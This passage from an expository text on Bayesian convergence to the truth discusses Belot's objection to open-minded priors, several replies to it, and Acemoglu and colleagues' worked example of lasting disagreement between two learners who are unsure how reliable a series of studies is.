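Belot uses the convergence theorems to object to Bayesian theory. He argues that it requires learners to be certain that they will succeed, even at tasks where failure is typical.

In Belot's main example, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one digit at a time, and the learner has to judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, which means that it eventually repeats the same block of digits forever. No finite number of digits can settle the question, so it seems reasonable to keep an open mind. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the digits so far, some continuations would bring the probability of "rational" to 50% or more and others would bring it below 50%.

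One such learner gives half the prior to the hypothesis that a fair coin produces every digit. The other half goes to the repeating sequences, with nine tenths of it on one, nine hundredths on another, and so on. When the next digit fits a particular repeating sequence, the odds of that sequence against the coin double, because the coin gave the digit a probability of only ½. When the next digit contradicts the most probable repeating sequence, the repeating sequences together lose at least nine tenths of their weight while the coin loses half, so their combined odds fall to a fifth or less of what they were. Someone who chose the digits could therefore push the learner's probability that the sequence repeats above 50%, then below it, and so on without end.

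Belot proves that every open-minded prior fails in this way on sequences that are "typical" in a topological sense, yet assigns probability zero to its own set of failures. Non-Bayesian methods for answering the question also fail on typical sequences, but their users, unlike Bayesians, can admit that they might fail.

Belot argues that a learner cannot dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, because they are ordinary hypotheses and observation eventually rules out every false one. He also rejects the reply that open-minded priors are irrational. Someone watching a physical system that may be chaotic or periodic has no reason to expect a finite record to show which it is.

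This form of the objection does not apply to a finite list of chance models, and Belot agrees that learning a coin's bias is easy. But a learner with such a list can be overconfident in a related way. If the list contains only A and B, the learner is certain that the proportion of *a*'s will settle at 80% or 50%. If the device in fact gives *a* on two runs in three, the learner is wrong, and typically ends up certain of A.

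### Replies to Belot

Cisewski and colleagues object to Belot's standard of typicality. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of 1s swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. A learner who took typical sequences seriously would have to expect this before seeing any data, which is an extreme opinion. Cisewski and colleagues propose that rival opinions are modest if new facts can resolve the dispute between them. The sceptic and the believer about model A are modest in this sense.

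Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that this attributes to Belot conditions that are too strong and that he does not endorse. They offer a more compelling version of the argument, modelled on Bruno de Finetti's case against requiring countable additivity.

Dropping countable additivity lets a Bayesian be modest about converging to the truth. Suppose a learner gives probability ½ to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates every digit in a binary sequence, and ½ to the hypothesis that the coin stops at some point and every later digit is 0. The learner regards all stopping points as equally probable, so each has probability zero, which countable additivity forbids. Every finite record then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the probability of each hypothesis stays at ½ forever, and the learner knows this in advance.

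Such priors can also mislead. The first hypothesis could instead be a biased coin that gives 0 nine times in ten. If the fair coin does stop, every later 0 multiplies the odds for the biased coin by 1.8, and the learner becomes certain of a falsehood. Gong et al. call credences deceptive when they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. They show that the "modest" credences proposed by Adam Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can be deceptive, and conclude that these credences are not modest.

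In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Simon Huttegger argues that most of the worry disappears if we treat convergence as a claim about an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) goes further and argues that standard probability theory cannot properly express the idea that some hypotheses lie forever beyond finite evidence. He proposes a nonstandard framework instead.

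The KL rates fit the finite reading well, because they show how much doubt should remain after a given number of runs. A learner who starts at even odds between A and B expects to give the false model an average probability of 7.7% after 25 runs and 0.089% after 100. No finite number of runs makes the learner certain of having found the truth. These figures hold only if A or B is true, so they don't correct the overconfidence that comes from a short list of candidates.

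### When people are unsure what the evidence means

Acemoglu and colleagues describe a problem that occurs even when both learners expect to find the truth. They assume that people are slightly unsure how the outcomes relate to the state.

Their example has two states and two signals. Suppose a policy either works or fails, and each study of it comes out positive or negative. The *reliability* of the studies is the long-run share that get the answer right. Ann thinks that it is about 75% and Bob thinks that it is about 70%, but neither is quite sure. Person i spreads probability over the possible reliabilities p with the density

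ε + (1 − ε)/λ if p is within λ/2 of person i's estimate, and ε otherwise

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.02, Ann is 99% sure that the reliability is within one percentage point of 75%, and spreads the other 1% evenly from 0 to 100%. The density is 49.51 inside the band and 0.01 outside it, a ratio of 4,951.

In the table, Ann starts with a probability of 1/3 that the policy works, and Bob starts with 2/3. After infinitely many studies, both know the share of positive results. If it is 75%, either the policy works and the studies' reliability is 75%, or the policy fails and their reliability is 25%. Ann's prior density for reliability is 4,951 times as high at 75% as at 25%, so she becomes nearly certain that the policy works. Bob's density is the same at both values, which lie outside the band around 70%. He concludes that the studies' reliability is outside the range he expected, and his probability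 that the policy works returns to 2/3.

| Long-run share of positive studies | Ann's final probability that the policy works | Bob's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.96% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 33.3% | 99.99% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 0.01% | 66.7% |

Ann's and Bob's final beliefs are always at least about a third apart. Before any study appears, Ann is 99% sure that she will learn the truth and that Bob will not, and Bob thinks the reverse. Smaller values of ε and λ or closer estimates do not remove this disagreement, as long as the two narrow bands do not overlap.

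Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a learner's confidence of finding the truth stays near 1 when the uncertainty about the signals is small. They also prove that agreement is fragile, because for every standard model some form of uncertainty leaves a lasting disagreement even as the uncertainty shrinks toward zero. If people's doubts about reliability follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails, the disagreement vanishes with the uncertainty. If the tails are thick, as in a Pareto distribution, some disagreement remains, and its size depends on how far apart the estimates are. With equal priors and a particular Pareto distribution, estimates of 75% and 70% leave a gap of about one percentage point, while 75% and 60% leave about 16. The large gap in the main example therefore depends heavily on its sharp-edged bands.

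Acemoglu and colleagues use an example about nuclear weapons inspectors to explain how positive studies could count against a policy. Radioactive residue at three sites is strong evidence of a secret programme, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the detectors were faulty.

Each candidate on Ann and Bob's finite list combines a state with a reliability. "Works, 75% reliable" and "fails, 25% reliable" give every outcome the same probability, so no evidence can change the odds between the two, and we cannot answer this objection by appealing to the KL rate. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still applies to Ann and Bob, and both end up expecting 75% of future studies to be positive.

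The disagreement can take a long time to appear, though. Suppose 75% of the studies are positive from the start. After about a dozen studies, Ann and Bob are both more than 99% sure that the policy works, because a reliability of either 70% or 75% makes "works" far more probable than "fails". Bob's narrow band fits the data worse than a reliability of exactly 75%, by 0.0040 nats per study. By a rough calculation, this misfit brings Bob back below 99% after about 700 studies, to 83% after about 1,500 and close to 67% after 2,500. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a period of agreement always exists, and can be as long as one likes, if the uncertainty is small enough and the learners would agree without it. Few policies get 700 studies, so a common prior may be a good approximation for as long as the dispute lasts.
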